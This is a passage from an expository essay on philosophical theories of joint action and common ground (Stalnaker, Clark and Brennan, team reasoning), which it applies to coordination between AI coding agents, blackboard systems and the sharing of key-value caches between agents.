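Friedenberg and Halpern find the counterexample compelling but think their own result still holds. D is the claim that everyone will do their part, whatever their reasons. The neighbours' mistake could still cause trouble if someone offered them a digger. Each would expect the other to refuse it, so they might spend all day on a job that neither wanted to do by hand. Knowing a partner's intentions is useful when plans change, but that doesn't make it essential to acting together.

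Kirk Ludwig's notion of joint action is broader and doesn't require participants to be sure that the others will do their parts. It covers someone passing buckets along a line to a fire at night who can't see whether anyone is still at the far end. Friedenberg and Halpern agree that some cooperation is like this. They reserve "joint behaviour" for the stricter kind, where one person's failure can waste everyone else's effort, so their disagreement with Ludwig is partly about which activities the term should cover.

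However, a broad notion can include too much. Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, considers two people who each happen to form the intention that both of them jump at the same time in accordance with a shared plan. They both jump, without having coordinated in any way. On Ludwig's account they seem to have acted together, although Ludwig holds that joint action requires some genuine coordination.

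Roy and Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Shared intentions, loose groups, and pooled knowledge*, look for a condition between these extremes. They study loose groups, such as bystanders at an accident, which have no formal structure and no fully open and reliable way to communicate. They argue that existing accounts require such people to know either too much or too little about each other. Their alternative, pooled knowledge, is related to distributed knowledge, which is roughly what a group could work out by combining everything its members know. One bystander may know there is a stretcher nearby, and another may know the injured man can be moved. If the bystanders are rational, pooled knowledge should lead one of them to step forward and coordinate the rest.

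That last step matters a lot. Between them, Jasper and Horace knew about all the bank's security systems, but that didn't make them partners. If no bystander steps forward, or the others can't hear the one who does, it is hard to see how the pooled knowledge could guide anyone. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest studying when pooled knowledge would lead to the action-stamped kind, which seems the right question.

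### Coordination without beliefs about beliefs

According to Butterfill and Sinigaglia, agents' actions have an outcome as their collective goal when some state, structure or situation coordinates the actions in a way that would normally help to bring the outcome about. The agents need not have beliefs about each other. In the simplest version of this view, agents act jointly whenever their actions have a collective goal.

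Butterfill and Sinigaglia illustrate this with two bear hunts. In one, hunters from villages on opposite sides of a mountain, unaware of each other, shoot at the same bear at the same moment. Neither shot would have been fatal alone, but together they kill it. In the other, two friends hide in a tree and do the same. All four hunters aim to kill the bear, but only the friends' shots have this as a collective goal, because nothing coordinates the villagers' shots.

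The account also extends easily to fungus-farming ants and foraging bees. Scent marks and other signals coordinate their actions, and the account applies whether or not an ant can represent another ant's beliefs.

In people, part of the coordination may come from motor representations, which prepare and control movement. If two people carrying a table each prepare the whole movement, including the other's share, and their preparations match, their movements will fit together. This applies Butterfill's idea of matching plans to the control of movement. Butterfill and Sinigaglia cite an experiment by della Gatta and colleagues (2017) as evidence that motor representations can give actions a collective goal. In the experiment, one person drew lines while another drew circles, and one person's movements affected the other's when they drew together but not when they drew in parallel.

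Critics say the account leaves out something essential, such as cooperation or commitment. A friend who leaves the tree halfway through the hunt has let the other down, and a collective goal doesn't explain why. Butterfill and Sinigaglia reply that intuitions won't settle the matter, since some of their own readers insisted that the villagers acted jointly too. They propose looking at mechanisms instead. If whatever produces commitment also produces collective goals, then commitment belongs in the account. If the mechanisms are separate, critics would need another reason to call commitment essential to joint action. For now, Butterfill and Sinigaglia accept neither the objection nor their own simple account.

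### Keeping control together

People can have all the intentions and beliefs an action requires and still not perform it. In a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a man at a party intends to spill his drink as a signal to start a robbery. The thought makes him so nervous that his hand shakes and the drink spills. His intention causes the spill, but he doesn't control it.

Mattei (2025), in *Joint Guidance*, describes a two-person case. Alice and Bob, climbers with linked harnesses, agree to lean back over the edge of a cliff on the count of three. On "three" they both faint from anxiety, slump into exactly the right position and descend in perfect synchrony. They shared an intention, and each expected the other to lean back, so an account based only on intentions and beliefs seems to wrongly count the descent as a joint action. Mattei concludes that a joint action must come from a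 capacity to guide it jointly.

This capacity has two components, task co-representation and a sense of commitment. In task co-representation, each participant represents their own and their partners' tasks in a single structure and uses it to predict what comes next. *Joint Guidance* supports this with experiments on the Simon effect, in which people respond faster with a left-hand key when a stimulus appears on the left, even if its position is irrelevant. The effect persists when two people share the task and each responds to only one of the cues, apparently because each also represents the other's response. Marmosets show it too, so it probably doesn't require sophisticated thought. But the effect also occurs between competitors, which is why Mattei adds a sense of commitment, a drive to carry on because someone is relying on you. People can feel this without common knowledge or having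 promised anything.

The simplest response to the climbers example is that each climber individually lost control, so perhaps joint action just requires every contribution to be an action. Mattei objects that no existing theory includes this requirement, but Salomone-Sehr's theory comes close, since it counts only doings to which a person's own agency is essential. Mattei's better argument is that partners must also adjust to each other, which individual control doesn't guarantee.

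Joint guidance also requires mutual modelling. Co-representation has to be mutual, and by Mattei's definition you feel committed when you believe your partner is relying on you to contribute. That seems to be at least a second-order belief, because relying on someone means expecting something of them. The account therefore removes the infinite series of beliefs but keeps its lower levels.

It has more trouble with Generals Y and Z. Mattei holds that joint action requires a loop in which participants respond to each other in real time, and Y had left before Z arrived. He allows that a sense of commitment can sustain joint action when co-representation is slight, for instance because the roles are very unequal. That might explain why each general did their part, but the real-time loop would still be missing.

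### Plans that nobody has to know about

Salomone-Sehr requires less than any of these. On his account, people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps to explain why they all conform to it. A plan describes some actions, their purposes, and how the actions depend on each other.

Suppose a vain dancer gives her best only when she is alone on stage, so her choreographer lies to her and arranges the stage so that she can't see the rest of the company. She thinks she is dancing a solo, but her steps are part of a group piece. Salomone-Sehr counts this as acting together, though he concedes it is a marginal case. The dancer doesn't meet Friedenberg and Halpern's condition, because she doesn't know that anyone else has a part.

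A plan doesn't need anyone to devise it either. Passengers leaving a packed subway carriage bump into the person in front or get stepped on from behind, and correct their pace until the whole line moves at one speed. Salomone-Sehr argues that each passenger's aim of getting out without a collision doesn't fully explain why they all keep to this speed, since that aim is compatible with a range of speeds. The explanation must also include the fact that they have settled on this one, so that anyone who departs from it now risks a collision.

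Salomone-Sehr also requires that a planner's plan bring about the actions in the way the plan itself specifies. In one example, a mother plans for her two children to clean their rooms and mentions this to their father, who is only half listening. The remark gives him the idea of making the elder child clean her room as a punishment, and her little sister copies her. The mother's plan causes both children to do what it prescribes, but not in the way it specifies, so they aren't carrying it out.

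His account describes large organisations well, where people may neither know nor care what their work contributes to. It is less convincing about subway passengers who put their feet on footprint stickers without knowing that the stickers are meant to prevent congestion. These passengers seem to share little more than people using a well-designed staircase do. The account also doesn't explain why friends painting a bridge would help each other or object if one of them left early. Salomone-Sehr replies that such obligations are optional, since an experimental dance company could agree that nobody has to stay or follow the choreography, and still perform together if everyone happens to do both.

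*Questioning Two Common Assumptions concerning Group Agency and Group Cognition* (Peck and Chemero, 2024) challenges the assumption that a group's actions must depend on what its members represent. Peck and Chemero discuss the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on US naval ships. Every three minutes in harbour, two sailors on deck take the bearings of landmarks, a third writes them down and a fourth draws lines on a chart to find the ship's position. None of them needs to know how to do the whole job. Ludwig has argued that a group's solving a problem consists only of its members each intentionally contributing to the solution. Peck and Chemero reply that some of these sailors don't know what the problem is.

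They propose that any process that would count as cognition in an individual organism should also count as cognition in a group. Likewise, if a group's behaviour is coordinated enough to look like an action, we should treat it as one, even if the members' mental representations played no substantial role.

The ship shows that nobody has to represent the whole task, but it is an odd example for this purpose because the crew's work consists of passing representations along, from a bearing to a spoken number to a line on a chart. Peck and Chemero's example of jazz musicians whose movements synchronize as they improvise fits the proposal better. Peck and Chemero also accept that any biological system might then count as an agent. They see this as a possible virtue, since some systems could be more agential than others. But they offer only a sketch, and they don't yet explain what distinguishes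 two friends painting a bridge from two strangers doing the same.

### What young children can do

The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie points out in *Intentional joint agency* (2013) that the usual philosophical definitions of shared intention require advanced skills in thinking about other minds. Yet young children seem to cooperate intentionally long before they master those skills. Her "lite" alternative relies on team reasoning, in which people see themselves as members of a group and ask what the group should do. She acknowledges that it has limits and that people sometimes need other routes to a shared intention.

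Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, works out what each mental ability contributes. He imagines a series of creatures that have beliefs and desires but can't make long-term plans:

| | Mental abilities | What they make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Creature 1 | Beliefs about what others do, but no desires about it | Adjusting to others, as in a simple game |
| Creature 2 | Desires about what others do as well | Wanting both to take part, and perhaps helping or coaxing the other |
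| Creature 3 | Beliefs and desires about others' minds as well | Wanting the other to take part willingly, and bargaining with it |

Asarnow argues that two creatures of the third kind can act jointly just as fully as two people who meet in the street and chat for a few blocks. His last condition for them is common true belief about what they both want, but he notes that this may be unnecessary if they can bargain without it.

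A toddler who hands her father bricks for a tower and tugs his sleeve when he stops resembles Creature 2. If they are building it together, she doesn't need beliefs about his beliefs. But she may have no way to care whether he is a willing partner. Creature 2 would be equally satisfied with someone who had been forced to help.

Friedenberg and Halpern could reply that a belief, as their logic defines it, doesn't have to be a thought. If, in every situation in the model, the toddler and her father add bricks only when each believes the other will join in, then every level of the series is true of them, even though she has never thought about a belief. The objection from children is therefore strong against accounts that require nested reasoning but weak against the theorem. However, the theorem, read this way, describes a pattern in what the pair do without explaining how the toddler manages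 it.

### AI agents that coordinate by habit

Suppose developers train two coding agents as a pair and reward them whenever their combined code works. One gets into the habit of recording every format change in a particular file, and the other of reading that file before it edits anything. Neither ever mentions the other in its reasoning.

Their actions plausibly have a collective goal, since Butterfill and Sinigaglia allow that habit can coordinate actions. The two agents also resemble Salomone-Sehr's passengers, because training tries out variations and keeps what works, so a common plan emerges without a planner. However, his account covers only activities that are intentional under some description, which is why he excludes honeybees, so the agents would need intentions, at least in a thin sense. The agents also differ from the passengers in why they conform. The passengers keep to their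 speed because changing it would still cause collisions. Once training ends and the agents' weights are fixed, departing from the routine may no longer have bad consequences for them, and the plan explains their conformity only through their history.

The pair meets Friedenberg and Halpern's condition if each agent acts because it expects the other to do its part. An agent could have this expectation without reasoning about it explicitly. Developers could test for it in the first agent by telling that agent that nobody will read the file. If it then stops writing there, or puts the information somewhere else, something in it is working like a belief about the reader. If it keeps writing to the file, it is more like the vain dancer, who would perform the same steps on an empty stage.

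Habit avoids the regress, but it is fitted to the partner an agent was trained with. Suppose the developers replace the second agent with one that looks for format changes in the merge messages. If both agents acted from habit, the new one would keep missing the changes the first one records. With even a simple model of its partner, the first agent could notice where the new one looks and start writing there. But if both can adapt this way, they may switch at the same time, leaving the first writing in the merge messages while the second reads the file. To avoid that, each has to consider what the other expects it to do.

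## How common ground is built and how it constrains action

Coding agents that can exchange messages don't have to guess where to record format changes. One can propose a file, and if the other agrees, their agreement becomes part of their common ground.

Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines a proposition p as common ground in a group if everyone accepts p for the purposes of the conversation and it is common belief that everyone does.

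To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, and to ignore for the time being the possibility that it is false. The simplest reason is belief, but people also accept propositions to simplify a problem, plan for an emergency or give an accused person a fair hearing.

### Accepting what nobody believes

At a party, Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man has water in his cocktail glass. He could correct her, but the drink doesn't matter, so he accepts her description. It is now common ground that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob knows this is false. Alice may know it too, and may have chosen the description because she thought Bob would mistake the water for a martini. In that case both accept something neither believes, and they still talk about the right man.

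For a proposition to be common ground, Stalnaker requires that everyone accept it, whether or not they believe it. They must also believe that everyone accepts it, believe that everyone believes this, and so on. He requires belief at these higher levels because pretending that information is available doesn't make it available. Even a liar needs the listener to have the information required to interpret the lie.

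Suppose a driver stopped for speeding asks the police officer whether they could settle the matter right there. Both know that the driver is offering a bribe, and each knows that the other knows. Stalnaker suggested in later work that something like this can be common belief without being common ground, because one party won't acknowledge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) objects that this conflicts with his view that belief is a kind of acceptance, which makes anything commonly believed common ground automatically. The objection seems right. Stalnaker could reply that only what people are prepared to use openly counts as accepted, but then belief would no longer be enough for acceptance.

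### Eight possible situations

Stalnaker represents common ground as the set of possible situations that fit everything the participants have accepted. When they accept a new statement, they remove the situations in which it is false.

Suppose three yes-or-no questions matter to coding agents A and B. Is the new format final? Has A converted the old files? Does B's code read the new format? If they have settled none of these, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations.

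| Situation | Format final? | Files converted? | B's code reads new format? | Removed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | step 4 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | step 4 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | step 3 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | remains |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | step 1 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | step 1 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | step 1 |
| 8 | no | no | no | step 1 |

1. A writes that the new format is final, and B accepts this. Four situations remain.
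2. A writes that it has converted the old files. B has just opened one that is still in the old format, so it rejects the statement. All four situations remain.
3. B writes that its code reads the new format only if A has converted the old files. A accepts this, which removes situation 3.
4. A checks, finds that its conversion script crashed, and writes that it hasn't converted the files. B accepts this, and only situation 4 remains.

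It is now common ground that B's code doesn't read the new format. Neither agent wrote that, but it followed from what they had accepted.

The one effect of the rejected statement was to make it common ground that A had made the claim and B had rejected it, but that doesn't answer any of the three questions.

People can also add something to the common ground without stating it. If Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport, Bob learns that she has a sister. He can tell that Alice is taking this for granted, and he has no reason to doubt it, so it becomes common ground. Stalnaker calls this accommodation. It fails when the listener can't tell what the speaker is taking for granted, as when Alice says "she" and gestures vaguely towards several women.

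The set of situations doesn't show that information is common, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same set could represent what two people happen to know separately. It also doesn't distinguish a promise from a forecast. If B writes that it will update its code by noon, removing the situations in which it doesn't do so fails to record that A can now hold B to it.

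### Getting a message understood

Each step above assumed that the message got through. Clark and Brennan (1991) describe in *Grounding in Communication* how people make sure of this. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She checks the question by replying "have a car?", he confirms it with "yeah", and she answers "no".

Clark and Brennan divide such an exchange into two phases. In the presentation phase, Alan produces some words for Barbara to consider. In the acceptance phase, she gives him evidence that she has understood them. She may not have noticed that he spoke, may have misheard him, or may have heard him correctly without understanding what he meant. Her query suggests that she heard the last few words but wasn't sure of their meaning. Alan's "yeah" repairs the problem, and the acceptance phase ends when she starts to answer.

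"Acceptance" here has a different meaning than in Stalnaker's theory. B's reply showed that it understood the claim that A had converted the files, so the claim passed Clark and Brennan's acceptance phase even though B refused to treat it as true.

Alan and Barbara can stop when they mutually believe that she has understood well enough for current purposes. What counts as enough varies. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated back the telephone number they were given more than 70% of the time, whereas a friend telling a story may need only a nod. A person reading out an address often breaks it into pieces and waits for the listener to repeat each one. In one call, a speaker discovered from the repetition that the listener had heard "forty-nine" as "forty-one".

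If every acknowledgement needed its own acknowledgement, the process would never end, as with the two generals. Clark and Brennan reply that some evidence doesn't need a separate message. Barbara's "no" shows that she understood the question and also moves the conversation on. This explains why people stop acknowledging each other, but the impossibility proof still applies. The standard allows imperfect understanding but still requires mutual belief, so partners on an unreliable channel would again have to settle for high confidence.

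How much effort grounding takes depends on the medium. Face to face, a listener can nod while the speaker is still talking. Email doesn't allow this, but both sides can reread a message and the sender can revise it before sending. Taking turns by email is slow, so people put more into each message. Coding agents that write to each other's mailboxes are in much the same position. A long message may contain several assumptions, and its sender may have built on all of them before a correction arrives.

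Repair also depends on somebody noticing a problem. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a common breakdown in which nobody does. One party wrongly assumes that another knows something. The other doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so it asks nothing, and the first party takes the silence as confirmation.

In one of their cases, a dispatcher rerouted a Miami-bound flight around a line of thunderstorms. A second air traffic control centre put the plane back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming that the controllers there knew about the storms. The dispatcher had turned to about 30 other flights and didn't know that anyone had reconsidered the route. The plane had to circle south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through them to land.

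### Communities and partners

Partners don't have to build all their common ground from nothing. *Grounding in Conversation* (Kruijff-Korbayová, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of common ground by the evidence for them. Communal common ground is based on membership of the same community, such as speakers of one language or students at one university. Personal common ground is based on what people have done, seen and discussed together.

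Most exchanges draw on both knowledge shared across a community and knowledge shared by the people in a particular situation. In a case from Klein and colleagues, two anaesthetists needed only ten words to agree that a patient's heart was now beating too fast, and that this was better than too slow. They shared the vocabulary with their whole profession, but the remarks made sense only to people who were following that operation.

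If an operator replaces B with another coding agent, A can still assume that its partner knows what a merge is, but the new agent won't know what A and B agreed unless someone tells it.

Either kind of presumption can be wrong. Kruijff-Korbayová notes that individuals act on their own assumptions about what is shared, since only an omniscient being could see all of the common ground.

### What common ground rules out

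The most basic effect of common ground is on what words refer to. If A and B have been discussing one conversion script, "fix the script" means that one. B could edit a different script, but that would be a mistake. Common ground also means that very short signals can be enough. In a relay race, the waiting runner reaches back for the baton on hearing a single agreed word.

Common ground also rules out options. Suppose A is considering merging its new format immediately. The merge would work only in situation 1, where the format is final, A has converted the files and B's code can read them. At the start, situation 1 is still possible. Once only situation 4 remains, both agents can see that the merge would break the program, so B can leave its own code alone for now, confident that A won't merge. If A had learned privately that the conversion had failed, B couldn't be confident of this.

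Partners also accept roles. Klein and colleagues adapt an example in which one driver follows another home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If they have agreed on this, the leader slows down, avoids running traffic lights and passes up a shorter but more complicated route. If they haven't, the follower may see the leader turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost and drive off on his own. She may then circle back to look for him.

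If two drivers have agreed to travel in convoy, one who wants to leave should tell the other first, because the other will otherwise keep acting on the agreement without knowing it has ended. Two chess players also have plenty of common ground, including the rules and the position on the board, but neither has to warn the other of a change of plan. A warning is due when a partner is entitled to rely on what was agreed. Common ground shows what the partner is relying on, but the entitlement seems to come from the agreement to act together, which is closer to a joint commitment.

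### When one party privately changes its mind

Suppose A and B have accepted that the new format is final. A then finds a problem with how the format stores dates and privately stops believing it is final.

A might still treat the format as final, perhaps because A can fix the dates in a later version. Then the common ground is intact. A keeps to the format, B writes code for it, and their work fits together. A theory that equated common ground with common belief would imply that they had lost it, even though their cooperation hasn't changed, which is a good reason to define common ground by acceptance instead.

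But A might start using a different format without telling B. A then no longer accepts the proposition, so by Stalnaker's definition it is no longer common ground, though B still thinks it is. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the participants differ about what is common ground.

By definition, common ground ends when A stops accepting the proposition, which is exactly when A most needs to say something. This is a problem for the claim that common ground constrains action, because the constraint would be weak if A could escape it just by no longer accepting the proposition.

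One answer is that A is constrained by what it knows about B. B is still writing code for the old agreement, so A has a reason to warn B if it wants the joint work to succeed. This makes mutual modelling central again. Another answer is that common ground consists of people's commitments to each other instead of their mental states, a rival view described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A's commitment would presumably survive its private change of mind. The second answer better explains why B could complain even if A had forgotten about B. The first requires less of the agents and is easier to apply to software, because we can test what A expects B to do. On either answer, the original claim needs amending, because A is bound by B's continuing reliance on the agreement or by A's commitment to B, and not just by the fact that both accept it.

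### A logic for several sources

The conversion example used a single conversation, but partners also have common ground from elsewhere, and these sources can conflict. *Logics of Common Ground* (Miller, Pfau and colleagues, 2017) develops four increasingly complex logics, partly to deal with this.

Their simplest logic equates common ground with common belief. The next brings in acceptance. With EA(p) for "everyone accepts p" and C for common belief, it defines common ground as

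CA(p) = C(EA(p)).

Stalnaker's definition also requires that everyone accept p. Miller and colleagues prove that this follows from the common belief that everyone accepts p, given their assumption that agents are right about what they themselves accept. If that belief is common, each agent believes that it accepts p, and therefore does accept it.

Their third logic attaches acceptance to a context, which can be a group or an activity. The same people can then accept p in one context and its opposite in another. To keep the peace, a family might accept that going to the same holiday resort every year is great, while the two children accept between themselves that it isn't. This would be impossible with common belief, because whatever a group commonly believes is also commonly believed in every part of the group.

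The fourth logic combines contexts. For example, a drone and its operator on a search and rescue mission share the assumption, from earlier missions, that a certain lake is dry. Their organisation has a rule that its teams search dry areas. Neither source alone implies that they should search the lake, but the two together do. During the mission, the drone detects water in the lake and reports it. What they accept in the current activity takes precedence, so they drop that assumption. The rule still stands, but it no longer requires them to search the lake.

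Putting the current activity first is sensible, because partners wouldn't have accepted something that contradicts their background assumptions unless they meant it to override them. But the logic crudely discards a whole source if anything in it conflicts with a source of higher precedence. If the drone and operator had also learned from earlier missions how high the operator likes to fly, that would be discarded along with the information about the dry lake. The logic also treats the relevant sources and their ranking as given, though partners could easily disagree about both.

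If something is common ground, it is common belief that it is, but participants may not realise when something isn't common ground. This result fits the failures described above. Miller and colleagues report discovering, as they worked on the logic, that they didn't have common ground about what "common ground" meant.

### A card game without talking

*Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2024) simulates a simple version of how partners reach common ground, a process Miller and colleagues don't model. The simulation uses a cooperative card game called The Game.

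Two players share a deck of 98 cards, numbered 2 to 99, and hold seven each. They take turns adding at least two cards to any of four piles, which count either up from 1 or down from 100. A card exactly 10 away from the top card can go on a pile in either direction. After each turn, the player refills their hand. The score is the number of cards they play before someone gets stuck. In this version, they can't talk or show their cards. A player who puts down too many cards may close off a pile the other needs, but a player who waits too long may lose the chance to play.

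The agents are simple programs, not language models. Each has adjustable settings for how much it gains by waiting and how readily it plays extra cards. It tracks how many cards its partner plays and adjusts the second setting in response, which Van der Meulen and colleagues count as an implicit form of modelling the partner. An agent assumes common ground exists and stops adjusting once its partner's behaviour has stopped changing and its own adjustments no longer change the score.

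The simulation ran for 100 rounds of 50 games. Agents that started with low, medium or high skill all ended up playing 87 to 90 cards. In a comparison over 30 rounds, agents that adapted to each other did significantly better than agents that played only for themselves, with an average gain of about 2.6 cards implied by the reported statistics. After both agents stopped adjusting, their scores stayed level.

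Adapting to the partner produced the gain, and common ground preserved it after the adapting stopped. The agents remained different, and one could stay more eager than the other as long as their styles fitted together.

When an agent wrongly assumed common ground, the pair moved back towards playing selfishly, slowly if only one agent was wrong and rapidly if both were. Even a successful pair could get stuck with a mediocre strategy, because neither agent was still looking for a better one.

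The simulation is weaker evidence than its vocabulary suggests. The agents stopped modelling each other because their designers had programmed them to stop under certain conditions. The results show that this did no harm when their behaviour had stabilised, which might be true of any two learning programs in a stable arrangement. Neither agent had explicit beliefs about what the other accepted, so their "common ground" is closer to a pair of matching habits than to anything in Stalnaker's theory.

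### Modelling less without ceasing to model

Van der Meulen and colleagues compare this pattern to everyday driving. People who drive on the same side of the road don't normally think about each other's beliefs, but when someone comes towards them on the wrong side, they immediately wonder whether that driver knows the rules.

This suggests that partners mostly model each other while they are building common ground, and mostly rely on that common ground when they act, as with the friends who agreed on a colour on Monday and simply painted on Tuesday. They return to modelling each other when something goes wrong. An account that required them to reason constantly about each other's minds would treat the most difficult kind of cooperation as the normal case.

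By Stalnaker's definition, common ground still requires some mutual modelling, because each participant must believe that the others accept what is common ground, and that is a belief about their minds. Common ground can save partners the effort of working out these beliefs again each time. But if partners also lose the ability to revise them, they end up like the agents that wrongly assumed common ground, unable to notice when they no longer share it.

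A and B might therefore give each other little thought as long as the file lists every format change. If B finds data in a format that the file doesn't mention, it has to start thinking about A again. A may have forgotten to update the file, in which case a reminder would be enough. A may never have read B's reply agreeing to use the file, in which case they would have to make the agreement again. Or A may have decided to do something else, and B would need to find out what A is now trying to do.

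## What AI systems can share: training, context, records and internal states

A and B had a lot in common before they agreed to use the file. If they are copies of one model, they can use the same programming languages and tend to work in similar ways. Their operator may have given them the same project instructions, and both can open the same files. Engineers have also found ways to pass one model's internal state to another without turning it into text.

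It isn't obvious which of these, if any, would give A and B a shared representational field, meaning a stock of representations that each uses and believes the other uses. The phrase could refer to separate minds with much the same content, a public record that everyone consults, or what philosophers call the we-mode, a way of representing things as "ours" that doesn't reduce to what each participant represents individually.

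### Overlapping minds and public records

Overlap between separate minds is the most modest of these ideas, since it needs neither a group mind nor nested beliefs, but it can still help a group outperform its members. *Mirroring and beyond* describes how animals and people who keep adapting to each other become aligned. A shoal of fish can follow a trace of food too weak for any one fish to follow, and a flock of homing pigeons can navigate better than its best member.

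People can have things in common without knowing it. Two strangers may love the same obscure novel, but neither can joke about it and expect the other to laugh. Joint work also doesn't always require people to have things in common. A surgeon and an anaesthetist cooperate partly by attending to different things.

Two people can share a public record without anyone having to compare what is in their minds. The chart on a ship's bridge, for example, is a single object that remains after the crew members who marked it go off duty. But its pencil marks represent a position only to someone who can read them, and two people may read the same line differently or not look at the chart at all. So even with a shared record, sharing what it represents still depends on its readers.

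### The we-mode

According to *Social cognition in the we-mode* (Gallotti and Frith, 2013), people who act together represent their contributions as parts of something they will do "as a we". For example, if Mary and John help a friend in difficulty, Mary sees her actions as her part of their helping and John's as his part. This differs from overlap in content, because Mary and John needn't have the same content in mind.

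The we-mode is supposed to change which actions people see as available. In one of Gallotti and Frith's illustrations, Mr Blue sits at a table with several mugs. When Mr Red sits down too, a mug that is beyond Mr Blue's reach but near Mr Red becomes an option for Mr Blue, and a mug that is within Mr Blue's reach but hidden from Mr Red becomes less prominent. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, suggests that each partner's map of what matters shifts towards roughly the group's average. That is close to a "shared field", although each person still has a separate map.

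Gallotti and Frith also cite an experiment in which two people sat side by side and responded to hands on a screen. They responded faster when the screen showed two left hands, which implied two people, than when it showed a left and a right hand, which implied one, even though each participant's own task was the same in both conditions. Gallotti and Frith acknowledge that people also keep track of the viewpoints of bystanders they will never interact with, so they add that partners in the we-mode must reason as a team.

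The best argument that team reasoning is special comes from a game called Hi-Lo. Suppose A and B must each choose a date format without communicating. Each gains 10 if both choose the fast format, 5 if both choose the slow one, and nothing if they differ. A should choose the fast format if B is more than one-third likely to choose it. But B's choice depends on what B expects of A, and ordinary game theory allows both to settle on the slow one. Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, explains that caring about the group doesn't solve this, because someone who asks "what should I do for us?" still has to guess what the other will do. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?", sees that the best of the four combinations is for both to choose the fast format, and so chooses it.

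This argument isn't conclusive. An agent that reasons one level deep and assumes its partner chooses at random would put the chance of "fast" at one-half, which is above one-third, so it would choose the fast format without reasoning as a "we". A defender of team reasoning could fairly reply that the agent gets the right answer from an arbitrary assumption about its partner.

Philosophers also disagree about what the we-mode is. On one of Raimo Tuomela's definitions, a member of a group "we-intends" an action if he intends to do his part, partly because he believes that enough others will do theirs and that the participants mutually believe this. Petersson objects that someone could meet this definition and still ask what he should do for the group, and so could end up choosing the slow format. Tuomela says that what matters is how a person holds the intention, but his definition puts the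 group into the intention's content.

On Petersson's alternative, a person can hold an intention from the group's perspective, so that it succeeds only if the group performs the action, even if the group is not part of what the person thinks. Petersson compares this to a woman saying "it's raining" just after phoning home. Whether she is right depends on the weather there, though she didn't mention home.

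In *One step forward, two steps back*, Di Paolo, De Jaegher and Gallagher (2013) find it paradoxical that the we-mode is both irreducibly collective and a property of individuals. Petersson's account partly answers them, because the individual has the intention and only its perspective is collective. But they also object that Gallotti and Frith can't explain how people's we-modes get coordinated, which is harder to answer. If A takes the group's perspective and B doesn't, A may be the only one to choose the fast format. Petersson leaves it to communication, joint awareness or other cues to bring both partners to the same perspective.

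### Shared weights and shared context

Copies of one model have the same weights, so their knowledge and tendencies overlap to an unusual degree. A copy that knows it is dealing with another copy can assume at least as much about it as members of a community assume about each other.

Less common ground can be assumed between different models. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal states of two models from the same family, one with about 4 billion weights and the other with 0.6 billion. The states were far apart, even for the same text. That alone doesn't show that the models represented different things, since two models can encode the same content differently, and a small trained network could translate one model's states into the other's range. But the translated states covered only part of that range. Fu and colleagues also found that models with similar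 overall scores often got different questions right.

Operators can increase the overlap by putting the same text into several agents' contexts. They can also use this text, unlike weights, to tell each agent who else has received it.

### Blackboards

AI researchers built systems around a public record long before language models. In the 1970s, the speech-understanding program Hearsay-II had separate modules for sounds, words and phrases that all wrote hypotheses to a shared data structure called a blackboard. When the blackboard held something a module could use, the module added a hypothesis of its own. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traces how the idea developed. *ARIADNE* (2026) describes the basic arrangement as indirect interaction, in which agents contribute to a structured workspace instead of addressing each other.

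A module in such a system needs no model of the other modules. For example, the module that handles words would respond to a guess about sounds in the same way whether another module or a person had entered it. So a blackboard can coordinate work towards one outcome without mutual modelling.

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents. The agents communicate only through the board and have no separate memory. A control unit selects which agents act next based on the question and the current messages. The agents include a planner, a critic, a decider and a conflict-resolver that looks for contradictions between messages.

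If every agent is told in its instructions that all of them read the board, a message on it comes close to a public event. But an agent may read a message without accepting it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that also stores each agent's beliefs in an explicit structure, with the evidence for every change and the reliability of its source. "Belief" here is an engineering term for a stored commitment that guides later action. A could then look up whether B accepts the new format, provided the stored entry actually guides what B does.

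### Passing internal states

For every token a language model reads, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the key to determine how relevant the earlier token is and draws information from the value. It stores these lists in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. The cache is a kind of working memory, and software can copy it from one agent to another.

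In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) pass internal states between copies of one model that act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner reads the question, then takes the numbers from its last layer, adjusts them and feeds them back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps. The system then puts the planner's whole cache in front of the critic's, layer by layer, and the critic continues from there. Only the solver produces text. Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than their comparison systems, with 71% to 84% fewer output tokens than agents that exchange text.

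Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless because they prove that receiving the cache has the same effect as receiving the earlier agent's outputs directly as input. They also estimate that one internal step in a model with 8 billion weights can hold as much information as about 377 tokens of text.

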